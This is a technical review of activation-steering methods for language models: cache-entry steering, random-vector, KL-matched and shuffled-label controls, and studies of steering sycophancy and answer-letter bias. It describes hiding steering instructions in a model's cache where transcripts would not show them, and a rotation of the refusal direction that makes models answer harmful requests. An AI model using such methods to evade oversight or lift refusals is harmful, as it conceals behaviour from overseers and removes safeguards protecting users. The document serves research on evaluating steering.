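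In a separate test on Qwen3, Liu and colleagues placed increasingly long passages in the opposite style before the model's reply. The prompt's effect weakened as the passages grew. Hidden-state steering was more stable than the prompt. Added entries kept their effect best on the two hardest styles, dismissive and anxious, though their effect on the dismissive style also weakened.

None of these experiments tested a one-time edit of an existing cache entry, so the results don't directly support one. The edited entry would be further back in the conversation with every turn. Software could also edit the entry for the last token of each new user message with very little extra computation, but the earlier edits would remain in the cache, and the right strength might change over the conversation.

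### Reused prefixes and shared servers

Many applications put the same text, such as a system prompt or a set of documents, before every request. A server can process that text once and reuse the cache. Pustovit tested this on 700 questions, 500 with Qwen3-8B and 200 with Llama-3.1-8B, and got exactly the same answers from a stored cache as from the text. In a task with five successive searches, Qwen needed 35 new tokens per question instead of 739.

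A cache saves only the work of processing the stored tokens again, because they still occupy memory and the model still attends to them. The cached text also has to follow the format the model expects. When Pustovit built the cache from plain text, without the markers that normally surround a system message, accuracy fell by about six points in both models. Unlike text, a cache works only with the model that produced it.

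A steered prefix can be stored in the same way, so no steering code runs when a request arrives. This is useful if every user should get the same behaviour. If requests that share a prefix need different behaviours, the software must copy the cached entries before editing them, or one user's setting will affect the others. Editing only the entries for the last token of each user's prompt avoids this problem, because that token comes after the shared prefix.

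When a server processes requests in batches, steering hidden states during decoding requires it to match each request with its own vector at every step. After a cache edit, the server can run every request with the ordinary code.

### Access to the cache alone

Some inference software lets users save, edit and reload a cache but offers no convenient way to modify hidden states while the model runs. Cache steering is then the only practical choice of the two methods. Researchers can also build the vectors with this software by running the contrasting prompts and reading the keys and values from the saved caches. Users of a service that accepts only text cannot use either method and can steer the model only through prompts.

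Write access to a cache is also a security risk. Liu and colleagues warn that steering through the cache could hide instructions that a reader would notice in an ordinary prompt, because nothing appears in the transcript. They recommend that operators disclose such steering, restrict who can use it and log its use. A server that reuses stored prefixes would need to log changes to the saved caches as well as requests.

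## Random vectors as a control

Any large enough disturbance changes what a model writes, so when a steered model behaves differently, the cause may be the size of the added vector rather than its direction. Researchers test for this by adding vectors of the same size in random directions. If the random vectors work as well as the difference vector, the experiment is no evidence that the difference vector's direction matters.

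The random-vector control matters most where a general disturbance could plausibly help. Cache steering is one such case, because its accuracy gains may come partly from longer replies.

### The procedure

1. Draw one number for each dimension of the hidden state from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Together they form a vector $g$.
2. Rescale $g$ to the length of the difference vector $s$:

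$$r=\lVert s\rVert\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}.$$

3. Add $c\,r$ at the same layer, to the same tokens, at the same strength $c$ and on the same prompts as $c\,s$, and measure the same outcome.
4. Repeat with new draws and see where the effect of $s$ falls among the random effects.

The normal distribution is suitable because it makes every direction equally likely. If the numbers were drawn evenly between −1 and 1, the vectors would fill a cube and point towards its corners too often.

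If the difference vector varies from token to token, the random vector has to match its length at each token. Turner and colleagues did this for their anger vector. The "Anger" and "Calm" prompts begin with the same start-of-text token, so the difference vector is zero at that position, and the random vector is zero there too.

Researchers usually choose the layer and strength that work best for the difference vector, then test random vectors only at that setting. This is fair if the comparison uses new prompts. Reusing the prompts from the selection step favors the difference vector, because it was tested at many settings and could have scored well at one of them by luck, while each random vector was tested at only one.

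Each random vector should also stay the same across all prompts, as the difference vector does. Drawing a new one for every prompt gives a good estimate of the average random effect, but it averages out the differences between directions, so the range of random effects looks too narrow.

### Why a random direction misses the difference vector

In a space with many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular. To see why, choose the axes so that the first one points along the difference vector. The cosine similarity between that vector and a random one is then the first coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of its $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages $1/d$. Positive and negative values are equally likely. The cosine therefore averages 0, with a standard deviation of

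$$\frac{1}{\sqrt d}.$$

The cosine between a random vector and the difference vector typically has a magnitude of 0.025 in GPT-2-XL, which has 1,600 dimensions, and about 0.016 in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096. In the Llama model, only about one random vector in 700 has a cosine above 0.05 or below -0.05. Adding a random vector of length 10 to that model's hidden state typically moves it by only 0.16 along the difference vector, so nearly all of the movement is in other directions.

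Random vectors tend to have larger cosines with a given vector in smaller spaces. One attention head's key or value has 128 numbers, so the cosine has a standard deviation of 0.088, and values of 0.15 or more are common enough to matter.

### How many draws

Suppose the difference vector were no better than a random one. Its effect would then be equally likely to take any rank among the $B$ random effects and itself. If $e$ is the effect of the difference vector and $e_b$ the effect of draw $b$, the p-value is

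$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b:\,e_b\ge e\}}{B+1}.$$

If two of 99 random vectors do at least as well as the difference vector, $p$ is 0.03. If none does, $p$ is 0.01. The smallest possible value with $B$ draws is $1/(B+1)$, so $p$ cannot be below about 0.048 with 20 draws or below 0.5 with one, however large the real effect is.

Testing more steering vectors requires more random vectors for each comparison. An experiment on seven behaviours in four models involves 28 comparisons, so a Bonferroni correction lowers the p-value threshold to 0.05/28, or about 0.0018. Reaching it takes at least 559 random vectors per comparison, because the smallest p-value possible with n random vectors is 1/(n + 1).

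Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran into the same limit in a part of *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* that did not involve steering. With 10,000 random resamples per comparison, the smallest possible p-value was about 0.0001, but their correction for 1,300 comparisons required the smallest p-value obtained to be below 0.00004. As they point out, no result could have been significant, however large.

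Testing more random vectors takes little compute when the outcome is the probability of an answer letter, which requires one pass through the model. It takes far more when the model has to write long replies for a judge to read. With only a few random vectors, the evidence depends on the size of the gap between their effects and the steering vector's effect, and on the assumption that more random vectors would give similar results.

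### Experiments where random vectors did little

Turner and colleagues found that a random vector matched to the anger vector at strength 1 changed GPT-2-XL's text little. A random vector matched to it at strength 10, the strength that produced angry text, shifted the output noticeably but left it about as coherent as before, so a test at strength 1 alone would have missed the shift.

Turner and colleagues also measured how much each vector changed the model's next-token probabilities over dozens of prompts. The random vector changed them more than the anger vector did. They take this as a sign that the anger vector is better targeted. The result also shows why the control has to measure the behaviour itself, since total change in the output would rank the random vector above the anger vector.

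*How Far Can You Steer?* compared contrastive activation addition with random vectors of the same length in four models and on seven behaviours, after fixing the layers and strengths. The difference vectors substantially outperformed the random ones.

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, used random vectors to test a direction that makes Qwen3 models check their work less. The method adds the direction at paragraph breaks in the model's reasoning, scaled to the norm of the hidden state it modifies. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, this shortened the output by 42.9% on a set of easy maths problems and by 31.3% on MATH-500, a harder set. Three random vectors with the same norm and schedule lengthened the output by 0% to 18.9% on the easy problems and by 5.2% to 7.6% on MATH-500. Accuracy barely changed. Three draws can't produce a p-value below 0.25, but the gap between the direction's effect and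 theirs is much larger than the spread among them.

Vitenko then moved the direction from a small model into larger ones, using a linear map fitted between the hidden states of the small model and those of each larger model. To check whether the map itself created an effect, Vitenko also put random directions from the small model through it. The random directions lengthened the output by 3.5% to 7.2% in three models, while the real direction shortened it by 30% to 35%.

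A separate test shows that a control is informative only where the outcome has room to move. Vitenko added one vector at one paragraph break, at a quarter of the hidden state's length, and counted how often the next paragraph began by doubting the work so far:

| Vector added | Before an ordinary paragraph | Before a paragraph starting with "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Towards doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
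| Towards continuing | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random | 6.5% | 94.1% |

The vector towards continuing had an effect only where the model was about to write "Wait". Before an ordinary paragraph, it did exactly as well as the random vector, because there was hardly any doubt to remove. Vitenko kept the strength low because at higher strengths even the control vectors suppressed doubt.

### Experiments where random vectors moved the outcome

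Random vectors have sometimes matched the intended ones. In *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models*, Farina, Esmeraldo and colleagues (2026) steered three models that answer Yes or No when asked whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. They built one vector from statements about pneumonia, one from X-rays with and without the disease, and one from affirmative and negative phrasing. For each vector, they drew 20 random vectors and added them at the same layer and strength.

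They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of pneumonia cases found with the share of Yes answers that were right. In MedGemma, the pneumonia-text vector raised F1 from 0.576 to 0.868 at the standard cutoff between Yes and No. The vector for affirmative phrasing, which is unrelated to pneumonia, raised it to 0.873.

The random vectors could also change F1 a lot. In the model CheXOne, the effects of all three steering vectors fell within or near the range of the random vectors' effects. In MedGemma, the effects of the image and phrasing vectors overlapped with the random range or came close to it.

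A random vector can raise the score because most of the test images are positive. Of the 624 X-rays, 390 showed pneumonia, so answering Yes to every one gives an F1 of 0.769. MedGemma's F1 before steering was well below that, so any change that made it answer Yes more often could raise its score without improving its ability to tell the images apart.

Farina and colleagues removed this advantage by using other images to choose the best cutoff for each condition. MedGemma's pneumonia-text vector had clearly outperformed the random vectors, so its effect on the answers was specific to its direction. But with the new cutoffs its F1 was 0.885, slightly below the unsteered model's 0.891, so the effect was of no diagnostic use.

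Only the third model, NV-Reason, kept a convincing gain, from 0.769 to 0.862 with the text vector and to 0.873 with the image vector. Its unsteered score matches that of always answering Yes, so it had plenty of room to improve. Farina and colleagues plot the ranges for random vectors at the standard cutoff, so there is no random range to compare with these adjusted gains.

Jung and colleagues found a random effect in a very different task. They had OLMo-3.1-32B write stories, and steered it along a direction that predicts whether the next event will change a relationship between characters. The control was one random direction, made exactly perpendicular to the real one and added at the same length. These are the changes in the average share of such events, in percentage points, over 100 stories per condition:

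| Direction added | Strength 8 | Strength 16 | Strength 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards relationship events | +3.60 | +17.13 | +26.07 |
| Away from relationship events | −13.69 | −24.36 | −32.70 |
| Random | −3.05 | −6.58 | −7.81 |

At the two higher strengths, the random vector lowered the share by 6.6 and 7.8 points. The share under the steering vector still differed from the share under the random vector by 18 to 34 points, in the intended direction both times, so the size of the added vector alone cannot explain the result.

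The choice of baseline matters more at strength 8. The rise is 3.60 points over no steering, which could easily be chance, but 6.65 points over the random direction, which is statistically significant. The second figure is larger only because the random direction itself lowers the score by 3.05 points.

Because the experiment used only one random direction, it can't show whether random directions generally reduce relationship events or this one happened to. The 95% interval for the random effect at strength 16, from −11.2 to −1.9 points, reflects only the variation among stories. Jung and colleagues call this control a "limited perturbation control". Testing twenty directions on five stories each would have used the same number of stories and shown how much the effect varies among directions, though the estimate for each direction would have been less precise.

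### Random planes

In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) rotate the hidden state instead of adding a vector to it. They choose a plane that contains the refusal direction and rotate the state's component in that plane to a chosen angle. As the angle moves through a full circle, models go from refusing harmful requests to answering them and back to refusing.

One control used a plane spanned by two random directions. Five of the six models showed little or no change in refusal at any angle. The sixth, Qwen2.5-3B, changed erratically and often wrote incoherent or irrelevant text. When one direction was the refusal direction and the other was random, steering controlled refusal less well in most models. Qwen2.5-7B still responded well, and in Llama-3.2-3B the effect remained clear but refusal occurred at different angles.

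This control matches the angle of the rotation but not the distance the state moves. A rotation changes only the part of the state inside the plane, and a random plane contains on average $2/d$ of the state's squared length. In Llama-3.1-8B, one of the six models, that part is about 2.2% as long as the whole state, so even a half turn moves the state by only 4.4% of its length. The refusal plane probably contains a larger part, since states on harmful and harmless prompts separate along it. The random rotation may therefore have had little effect because it moved the state less. A stricter control would add a random vector as long as the change each real rotation makes to the state.

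### Why beating random vectors is a low bar

Hidden states vary more in some directions than in others, and a model's weights respond more to some directions than to others. A random vector spreads its length over all directions, including many that the later layers hardly use, so a vector taken from the model's own states is more likely to have an effect than a random one, whatever it represents.

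Turner and colleagues built a vector from a string of random keystrokes and rescaled it to about the length of the strength-1 anger vector. It disrupted the model's text, although a purely random vector of that length had done almost nothing.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared vectors meant to make a model perform a particular task with other vectors of equal length. In a Llama model, the intended vector had a normalised effect of 0.824, while four comparison vectors ranged from −0.316 to 0.085. In a Qwen model, the intended vector scored 0.544, higher than a random vector (0.175) but lower than three other structured vectors (0.612 to 0.665). The random control alone would not have shown that the effect wasn't specific to the intended vector.

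An effect can also be large and specific to a direction without being the intended one. Before their main experiment, Jung and colleagues tried the same method on Gemma-4-31B with 30 stories per condition. At strength 8, steering towards relationship events lowered the share of those events by 11.7 points, and steering away lowered it by 13.9. Most of the steered stories degenerated at this strength, and all of them did at higher strengths, but none of the stories steered with the random direction degenerated. Gemma was clearly more sensitive to the chosen direction than to a random one, but the direction didn't control the content of the stories.

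A comparison with random vectors should take the sign of the effect into account. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) sets three conditions for claiming that a direction represents a concept such as Paris. Adding the Paris direction must make words about Paris more likely relative to words about a comparison concept such as Tokyo, adding the Tokyo direction must do the reverse, and adding random directions must not produce the effect. Stricter comparisons use vectors built from shuffled labels, or random vectors adjusted to cause the same off-target KL divergence as the real steering vector.

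### A random control for cache edits

No one seems to have published a random-vector control for adding vectors to cached keys and values. Kang and Kim's test on random prompt tokens comes closest, but they varied which keys they multiplied, not the direction of an added vector. The design below follows from how the cache works and is untested.

The edit that Belitsky and colleagues make consists of many separate vectors. In Llama-3.1-8B there are 256 value vectors, one for each of 8 heads in 32 layers, and another 256 key vectors if the edit includes keys. Each needs its own random counterpart of equal length:

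$$\hat S^v_{\ell,m}=\lVert S^v_{\ell,m}\rVert\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert},\qquad \hat S^k_{\ell,m}=\lVert S^k_{\ell,m}\rVert\,\frac{g'}{\lVert g'\rVert},$$

where $\ell$ is the layer, $m$ is the head, and $g$ and $g'$ are new draws of 128 numbers each time.

Matching only the total length would change where the edit acts. Suppose the real value shifts in two heads have lengths 3 and 1. One long random vector with the same total length would shift each head by about 2.2, which is too little for the first and more than twice the correct amount for the second. Keys and values also need separate matching, since Pustovit found that models tolerate value edits much better than key edits.

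Researchers should draw the random keys before RoPE and then rotate them to the position of the edited token:

$$k_j\leftarrow k_j+c^k R_j\hat S^k.$$

For one token in one prompt, it makes no difference whether the random key is drawn before or after rotation, because rotation doesn't change the normal distribution it is drawn from. The order matters when the edit covers several tokens or when the token's position varies between prompts. Drawing the random key before rotation keeps it the same vector relative to the model's unrotated keys, as a correctly built key difference would be. If the real keys were subtracted after rotation and the difference was added back without correction, the control should copy that procedure instead.

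A random vector added to a cached key can change attention much less than a steering vector of the same length. In a head of 128 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 0.09 with a given query. A steering vector with a cosine of 0.5 would change the attention score more than five times as much. Recording how much attention the edited entry receives in each condition would show whether the random vector has a weak effect only because it changes attention less.

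Independent draws also lose the links between layers. The real value shifts in neighbouring layers probably push later tokens in similar directions, because they come from similar hidden-state differences. If 32 layers each moved a token's state by one unit in the same direction, the total shift would be 32 units, but in independent random directions it would be only about 5.7. A second version of the control could use one random hidden-state vector, passed through the key and value matrices of every layer and then rescaled in each head. This would keep the links between layers and between keys and values, much as Vitenko sent random directions through the same map as the real direction.

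Every condition, including the unsteered run, should keep the neutral token that cache steering adds to the prompt. If the method normalises the edited entries, as Zhang and colleagues' method does, the random edits need the same normalisation.

The reasoning experiments should measure reply length as well as accuracy. Vitenko's random vectors made reasoning up to 19% longer on one set of problems, so a random cache edit might also make a model write more. If random edits lengthened replies and raised accuracy as much as the real edit, the vector's reasoning content would not explain the gain. If they lengthened replies without raising accuracy, extra length alone would be less likely to explain the real edit's gain.

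The main obstacle is computing time. If the replies were as long as those with the real edit, running 99 random edits on all 1,172 ARC-Challenge questions would take about four days on one GPU without batching. Batching would shorten this considerably. Using fewer questions would also save time, but the accuracy gains were so small that a smaller test could easily miss them.

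## Controls that separate the intended concept from its by-products

If a difference vector outperforms random vectors of the same length, its direction matters, but it may not represent the intended concept. Random vectors are nearly perpendicular to it, so the comparison doesn't test directions that partly overlap with it. A vector meant to reduce flattery might instead make the model answer "No" more often, prefer the letter B, or contradict users whether they are right or wrong. If the honest answers on the test share one of these features, such a vector will easily outperform random ones.

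Braun and colleagues also found that quite different vectors can steer about equally well. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that adding a direction the output doesn't respond to to a steering vector leaves the text unchanged. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that a particular vector is the model's own representation of a concept.

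Their experiments are weaker than this argument. For five traits in two models, they compared a mean-difference vector with one from PCA. The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait scores of the steered texts differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. But the scores would also be similar if neither vector had much effect, which seems the likelier explanation for the pair at −0.54.

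### Equal length is not equal disturbance

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured how strongly the output of four models responds to small changes in the hidden state. Mean-difference vectors for 50 concepts produced a 90.4% larger response than random vectors of the same length. Most of the sensitivity lay in about 1% of the dimensions, and the sensitive directions changed with the text. A random control vector matched only for length therefore disturbs the model less than the real vector does.

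Researchers can match the disturbance itself by measuring off-target KL. They run the model with and without steering on unrelated prompts $x$ and compare the next-token probabilities:

$$\kappa=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_t p(t\mid x)\,\log\frac{p(t\mid x)}{\tilde p(t\mid x)}\right],$$

where $p$ is the unsteered probability of token $t$ and $\tilde p$ the steered one. For a small intervention $c\,s$,

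$$\kappa\approx\tfrac12\,c^2\,s^\top G\,s,\qquad G=\mathbb{E}_x\left[J^\top\left(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\right)J\right].$$

The matrix $J$ contains the derivatives of the vocabulary scores with respect to the hidden state. KL is at its minimum of zero when there is no steering, so the formula has no term proportional to $c$. For one prompt, $s^\top Gs$ is the variance of the score changes that $s$ causes, with each token weighted by its probability. If $s$ raises every score equally, the variance is zero, and the softmax cancels the change.

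Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.5. A vector that raises one score by 0.2 and lowers the other by 0.2 gives a variance of 0.04 and a KL of about 0.02. A second vector of the same length that raises one score by 0.1 and lowers the other by 0.1 gives a KL of about 0.005. Doubling the second vector's strength makes the two KLs equal. Based on Shafran and Geva's figures, a random vector would typically need about 1.9 times the strength of a mean-difference vector of the same length to produce the same KL.

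In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove the formula for a single prompt and find that sensitivity in GPT-2 Small falls by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred directions. Shafran and Geva found that the predicted KL closely matched the actual KL for 64 random directions at 14 strengths. In control experiments, researchers usually adjust each vector's strength until the measured KL reaches the target, rather than relying on the approximation.

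At a fixed $\kappa$, the change in a behaviour score $f$ is approximately

$$\Delta f\approx\sqrt{2\kappa}\;\frac{s^\top\nabla f}{\sqrt{s^\top G\,s}}.$$

Scaling two steering vectors so that they disturb the model equally on a chosen set of prompts removes the effect of their lengths. The comparison then measures how much of each vector's disturbance goes into the intended behaviour. The match holds only for the chosen prompts and number of tokens, so two vectors that disturb recipes and weather reports equally may disturb the test questions unequally.

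A mean-difference vector is usually not the least disruptive way to produce an effect. Wang and colleagues used $G$ to compute directions that change a verb's form with the lowest KL. For the same change, mean-difference vectors caused a median of 1.4 times as much off-target KL as these directions in GPT-2 Small, 2.2 times in Llama-3-8B and 1.8 times in Qwen3-8B. "Off-target" has a different meaning here and refers to changes among unrelated words on the same prompt.

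### 960 comparison vectors at the same KL

In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) applied KL matching to a contrastive activation addition vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. On 128 two-choice questions, the vector raised the intended answer's score relative to the other answer's by an average of 4.23. They compared this vector with 960 others, each adjusted to an off-target KL between 0.09 and 0.11.

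A third of the control vectors were random in all dimensions. Another third were random combinations of the eight directions along which hidden states vary most. The rest were sign-randomised, meaning the researchers randomly chose whether to swap the positive and negative sides of each prompt pair, then recomputed the difference vector.

| Comparison vectors | 95th percentile of effect | Vectors above the real one | Standard deviation of cosine with the real vector | Cosine of 0.5 or more |
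|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, all dimensions | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Random, eight main directions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

The preregistered significance threshold was 0.01 after correction for three comparisons. The comparisons of the real vector with both kinds of random vector met this threshold (p = 0.009), but the comparison with the sign-randomised vectors did not (p = 0.016).

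The vector also failed a second requirement, which concerned the questions it affected worst. The seventh-lowest of its 128 effects was −1.5, which was not unusually good compared with any of the three groups. At least seven questions therefore moved clearly the wrong way. The researchers did not establish how often a vector specific to the intended concept would pass this requirement, so the failure is only weak evidence against the vector.

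Random vectors drawn from all dimensions averaged 1.12, or 26.5% of the real effect. A random direction and its opposite are equally likely, so effects that change sign with the vector should average to zero. The nonzero average therefore suggests that disturbing the model in almost any direction makes it somewhat less likely to give the sycophantic answer.

After seeing the results, Luo and colleagues grouped all 960 vectors by their cosine with the real one:

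| Average cosine with the real vector | Share of the real effect |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| −0.49 | −17% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

KL matching may explain part of the steep early rise. Suppose a vector has a cosine of 0.3 with the real vector, and the rest of it disturbs the output as little as a random vector does in Shafran and Geva's measurements. At equal length, it would cause about a third of the real vector's KL. Matching would then scale it up by a factor of 1.7, raising its component along the real vector from 30% to 51% of the real vector's length. The general effect of disturbing the output could account for some of the remaining difference.

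The profile shows that direction and sign matter, since vectors pointing the other way had the opposite effect. But a vector mostly perpendicular to the real vector can still produce most of its effect, so a large effect doesn't identify a unique direction. The three groups also differ in ways other than their cosines, and the data cover only one behaviour at one layer of one model.

### Why shuffled labels leave part of the vector in place

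Sign randomisation removes the link between the vector and the labels only on average. Over many shuffles, the shuffled vectors point towards the original as often as away from it, but any single one often keeps a large component along the original direction.

Suppose there are 100 pairs whose differences all have length 1, with a component of 0.6 along the average direction and the rest pointing in unrelated directions. If the members of each pair are swapped at random, the components of 0.6 mostly cancel in the new average, leaving about 0.06. The other parts cancel to the same degree, so the new average has a length of about 0.1. Its cosine with the original direction is therefore typically about 0.6 in absolute value, and rescaling the vector restores its strength. More pairs would shorten both parts by the same factor, leaving the cosine about the same.

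In general, if $d_i$ is the difference for pair $i$ and $u$ is the original direction with length 1, the standard deviation of the cosine is approximately

$$A=\frac{\mathrm{rms}_i(d_i\cdot u)}{\mathrm{rms}_i(\lVert d_i\rVert)},$$

where rms is the root mean square over pairs. For the Qwen vector, $A$ was 0.61 and the measured standard deviation 0.58. Across three sets of pairs and seven layers each, in two Qwen models, simulated values ranged from 0.44 to 0.92. Researchers can compute both numbers from the recorded hidden states without running the model again.

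All four sign-randomised vectors that beat the real one had cosines above 0.8 with it, so they were largely the same vector. This overlap doesn't invalidate the p-value, which assumes that if the labels made no difference, either side of each pair could equally well have been the positive one. But the real vector's failure to clearly beat a group that included close copies of itself is poor evidence that unrelated vectors would work as well.

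Swapping exactly half the pairs should reduce the overlap, because the average component along $u$ then cancels and only differences between pairs remain. Luo and colleagues used this balanced design in a later test with two behaviours, continuing English text in French and avoiding toxic language. The French vectors passed every comparison in Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, so the full set of requirements can be met. The toxicity vector passed only in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. None of these passes survived a check that allowed for small departures from the assumption about swapping.

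### Correcting the user or opposing the user

Reversing the sign of the sycophancy vector changed its effect from +4.23 to −3.90. A general disturbance would have pushed the answers the same way with either sign. But in the pairs used to build the vector, the positive answers always began with "No" and the negative ones with "Yes", so the effect of a vector that only made the model say "No" would also have reversed.

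Mirrored prompts can show whether a vector makes the model more truthful or just more likely to disagree with the user. In one prompt, the user says that the Sun orbits the Earth, and in the other, the user correctly says that the Earth orbits the Sun. A vector that makes the model more truthful should improve its answer to the mistaken user and leave its other answer unchanged. A vector that makes the model disagree will also appear to help with the mistaken user, but it will make the answer worse when the user is right.

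Luo and colleagues tested 64 facts this way in Qwen and DeepSeek, scoring either complete answer choices or the likelihood of correct and incorrect continuations. In all four combinations of model and scoring method, steering raised the score for the correct answer when the user was wrong. In three of them, it also lowered that score when the user was right, by 0.13 to 0.29, more than the permitted 0.10. Those vectors seem to have made the models oppose the user. Only Qwen, scored on complete choices, passed both parts of the test, but its accuracy when the user was wrong fell from 79.7% to 78.1%.

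Results were also mixed when the researchers repeated the experiment on new data, using claims from the fact-checking dataset FEVER. They used 512 examples to build the vector and 1,024 to test it. The intended answer's score rose by 0.37 in Qwen, but accuracy didn't clearly improve in any of the three models. In Gemma 3 27B, the vector and its reverse both lowered the score, although they should have had opposite effects.

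Human ratings of free text gave the opposite result. Three people rated replies to the mirrored prompts, limited to 64 tokens. In DeepSeek, steering raised the share of replies stating the correct fact by 17 percentage points when the user was wrong and by 3 points when the user was right. In Qwen, the changes were 2 points and zero. DeepSeek therefore passed when judged on its replies, despite having failed both score-based tests, while Qwen did not pass.

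The researchers could not use an automatic judge to settle the disagreement because its labels had an average F1 of 0.56 against the human ratings, below the 0.80 they had required in advance.

### Controls within a limit on lost ability

The results of *How Far Can You Steer?* were more favourable across its four models and seven behaviours. The study's main purpose was to find how strongly researchers can steer within a fixed limit on lost ability. After choosing a layer by behaviour alone, the experiment selected the strength

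$$c^*=\arg\max_c\;\mathrm{gain}(c)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\min_k L_k(c)\ge-\varepsilon.$$

Here $L_k(c)$ is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy on test $k$. The tests were MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. The paper set the limit $\varepsilon$ to 1, 3 or 5 percentage points and allowed a strength of zero. Plotting the largest gain against the permitted loss gives what the paper calls a behaviour-capability frontier.

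The experiment then froze each setting and tested it on new questions. The behavioural gains held up almost exactly, averaging 0.125 on the selection data and 0.124 on the new data, on a scale where 1 is certainty. Ability held up less well:

| Permitted loss | Settings with any steering, out of 56 | Still within the limit and effective on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
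| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

With 1,172 to 1,500 new questions per test, sampling error alone can push the cautious estimate below −1 point, so some failures at the strictest limit may not reflect a real loss.

The study compared each of the 109 distinct settings with 20 vectors of each control type:

| Control | Average gain of control vectors | Settings where the real vector beat the control's 97.5th percentile |
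|---|---|---|
| Random, same length | 0.001 | 96% |
| Shuffled labels | 0.001 | 72.5% |
| Random, same off-target KL | 0.003 | 84% |

All three averages are close to zero, while the real vectors averaged 0.124. This difference and the breadth of the experiment are good evidence that the learned directions matter. But the averages understate the controls' effects.

A vector computed from shuffled labels points towards the original as often as away from it, so the average gain from such vectors should be near zero even if some of them work very well. The last column is more informative, and shuffled labels are the hardest control to beat in that column. In Llama 3.1 8B, the real vector beat the shuffled vectors in only 53% of settings.

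The averages also combine steering towards and away from each behaviour. A disturbance that pushes the answers the same way in both cases counts as a gain in one and a loss in the other, so the general effect that SteerCheck measured in one direction would largely cancel out in these averages.

The two studies also set different thresholds. The SteerCheck vector beat 316 of 320 sign-randomised vectors (98.75%), which would count as a success under the 97.5th-percentile criterion. The verdict was negative because the preregistered test was stricter. *How Far Can You Steer?* used 20 draws per control, too few to apply such a strict test to a single setting.

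Further tests revealed side effects that the frontier did not show. At the 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 10.2 points on average, although the test had only 64 questions and the fall was clear in just 14 of 56 settings. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%. The limit protected only the abilities measured when the steering strength was chosen.

Sycophancy vectors built from questions on one topic, either language research or politics, moved answers on the other topic in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases. Nine of the 16 effects were statistically clear. Among vectors that clearly worked on their own topic, the median effect on the other topic was a little under half as large.

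Free text gave a more uneven picture. A language model rated replies for each behaviour from 0 to 4:

| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as intended in both steering directions. Hallucination rose in both, which suggests general damage to the model. No one checked this judge against human ratings, so the small differences are uncertain.

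### Answer meanings or answer letters

A vector can succeed by favouring an answer letter, even with fresh questions and matched KL. Gao, Peng and colleagues tested for this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) by keeping the vector fixed and changing how the answers were written. Their main dataset, NormBank, contains questions about whether behaviour in a given setting is taboo, normal or expected.

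The vectors were built with an answer key in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. Adding the vector from taboo towards expected should therefore make the model favour C over A. The test then changes the key so that A means expected, B taboo and C normal. If the vector carries the meaning, the model should now favour A over B, but if it carries the letters, the model will still favour C over A.

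With the original key, the vectors shifted the score difference by an average of 4.63 across four models, after subtracting the effect of random vectors. With the five other keys, they still shifted it by 3.00 to 4.13 towards the original letter. The shift towards the intended meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18 and was always smaller than the shift towards the letter.

The letters had also stayed in the same rows, so the vectors might have been favouring a position on the page. Gao and colleagues therefore varied the row order and replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or 1, 2 and 3. They counted Z and 3 as equivalent to C. These are the average shifts, without subtracting random effects:

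| Model | Towards the meaning | Towards the original or equivalent symbol | Towards the original row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

The vectors mainly followed the symbol in three models and the meaning in Qwen. The symbol effect was much stronger with the original letters. In Mistral, it fell from 4.68 with A, B and C to 0.97 with X, Y and Z and 0.32 with numbers.

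A small part of each vector carried the symbol effect. The researchers found the directions that most changed the model's preference between answer letters, then split the vector into a part along those directions and a remainder. The part along them had 15.4% of the squared length but kept 96.3% of the symbol effect, while the remainder kept 1%. The remainder also had little effect on the intended answer, so removing the part along the letter directions did not leave a good vector for the intended meaning.

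The choice of layer may explain why the problem was so severe. The main experiment steered three quarters of the way through each model, later than most contrastive activation addition experiments. In a separate comparison of layers, the vectors followed the meaning slightly more than the symbol at the halfway point, but followed the symbol more from 62.5% of the way through onwards. On a dataset of everyday moral judgements, where the researchers used middle layers, the vectors followed the meaning on average. That difference could come from the layer, the task or both.

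Balancing the letters during construction also helps. When Gao and colleagues averaged vectors built under all six keys, the preference for symbols over meanings shrank in every model and remained positive only in Mistral. The balanced vector was less effective with the original letters but more effective when the model had to answer with the words themselves.

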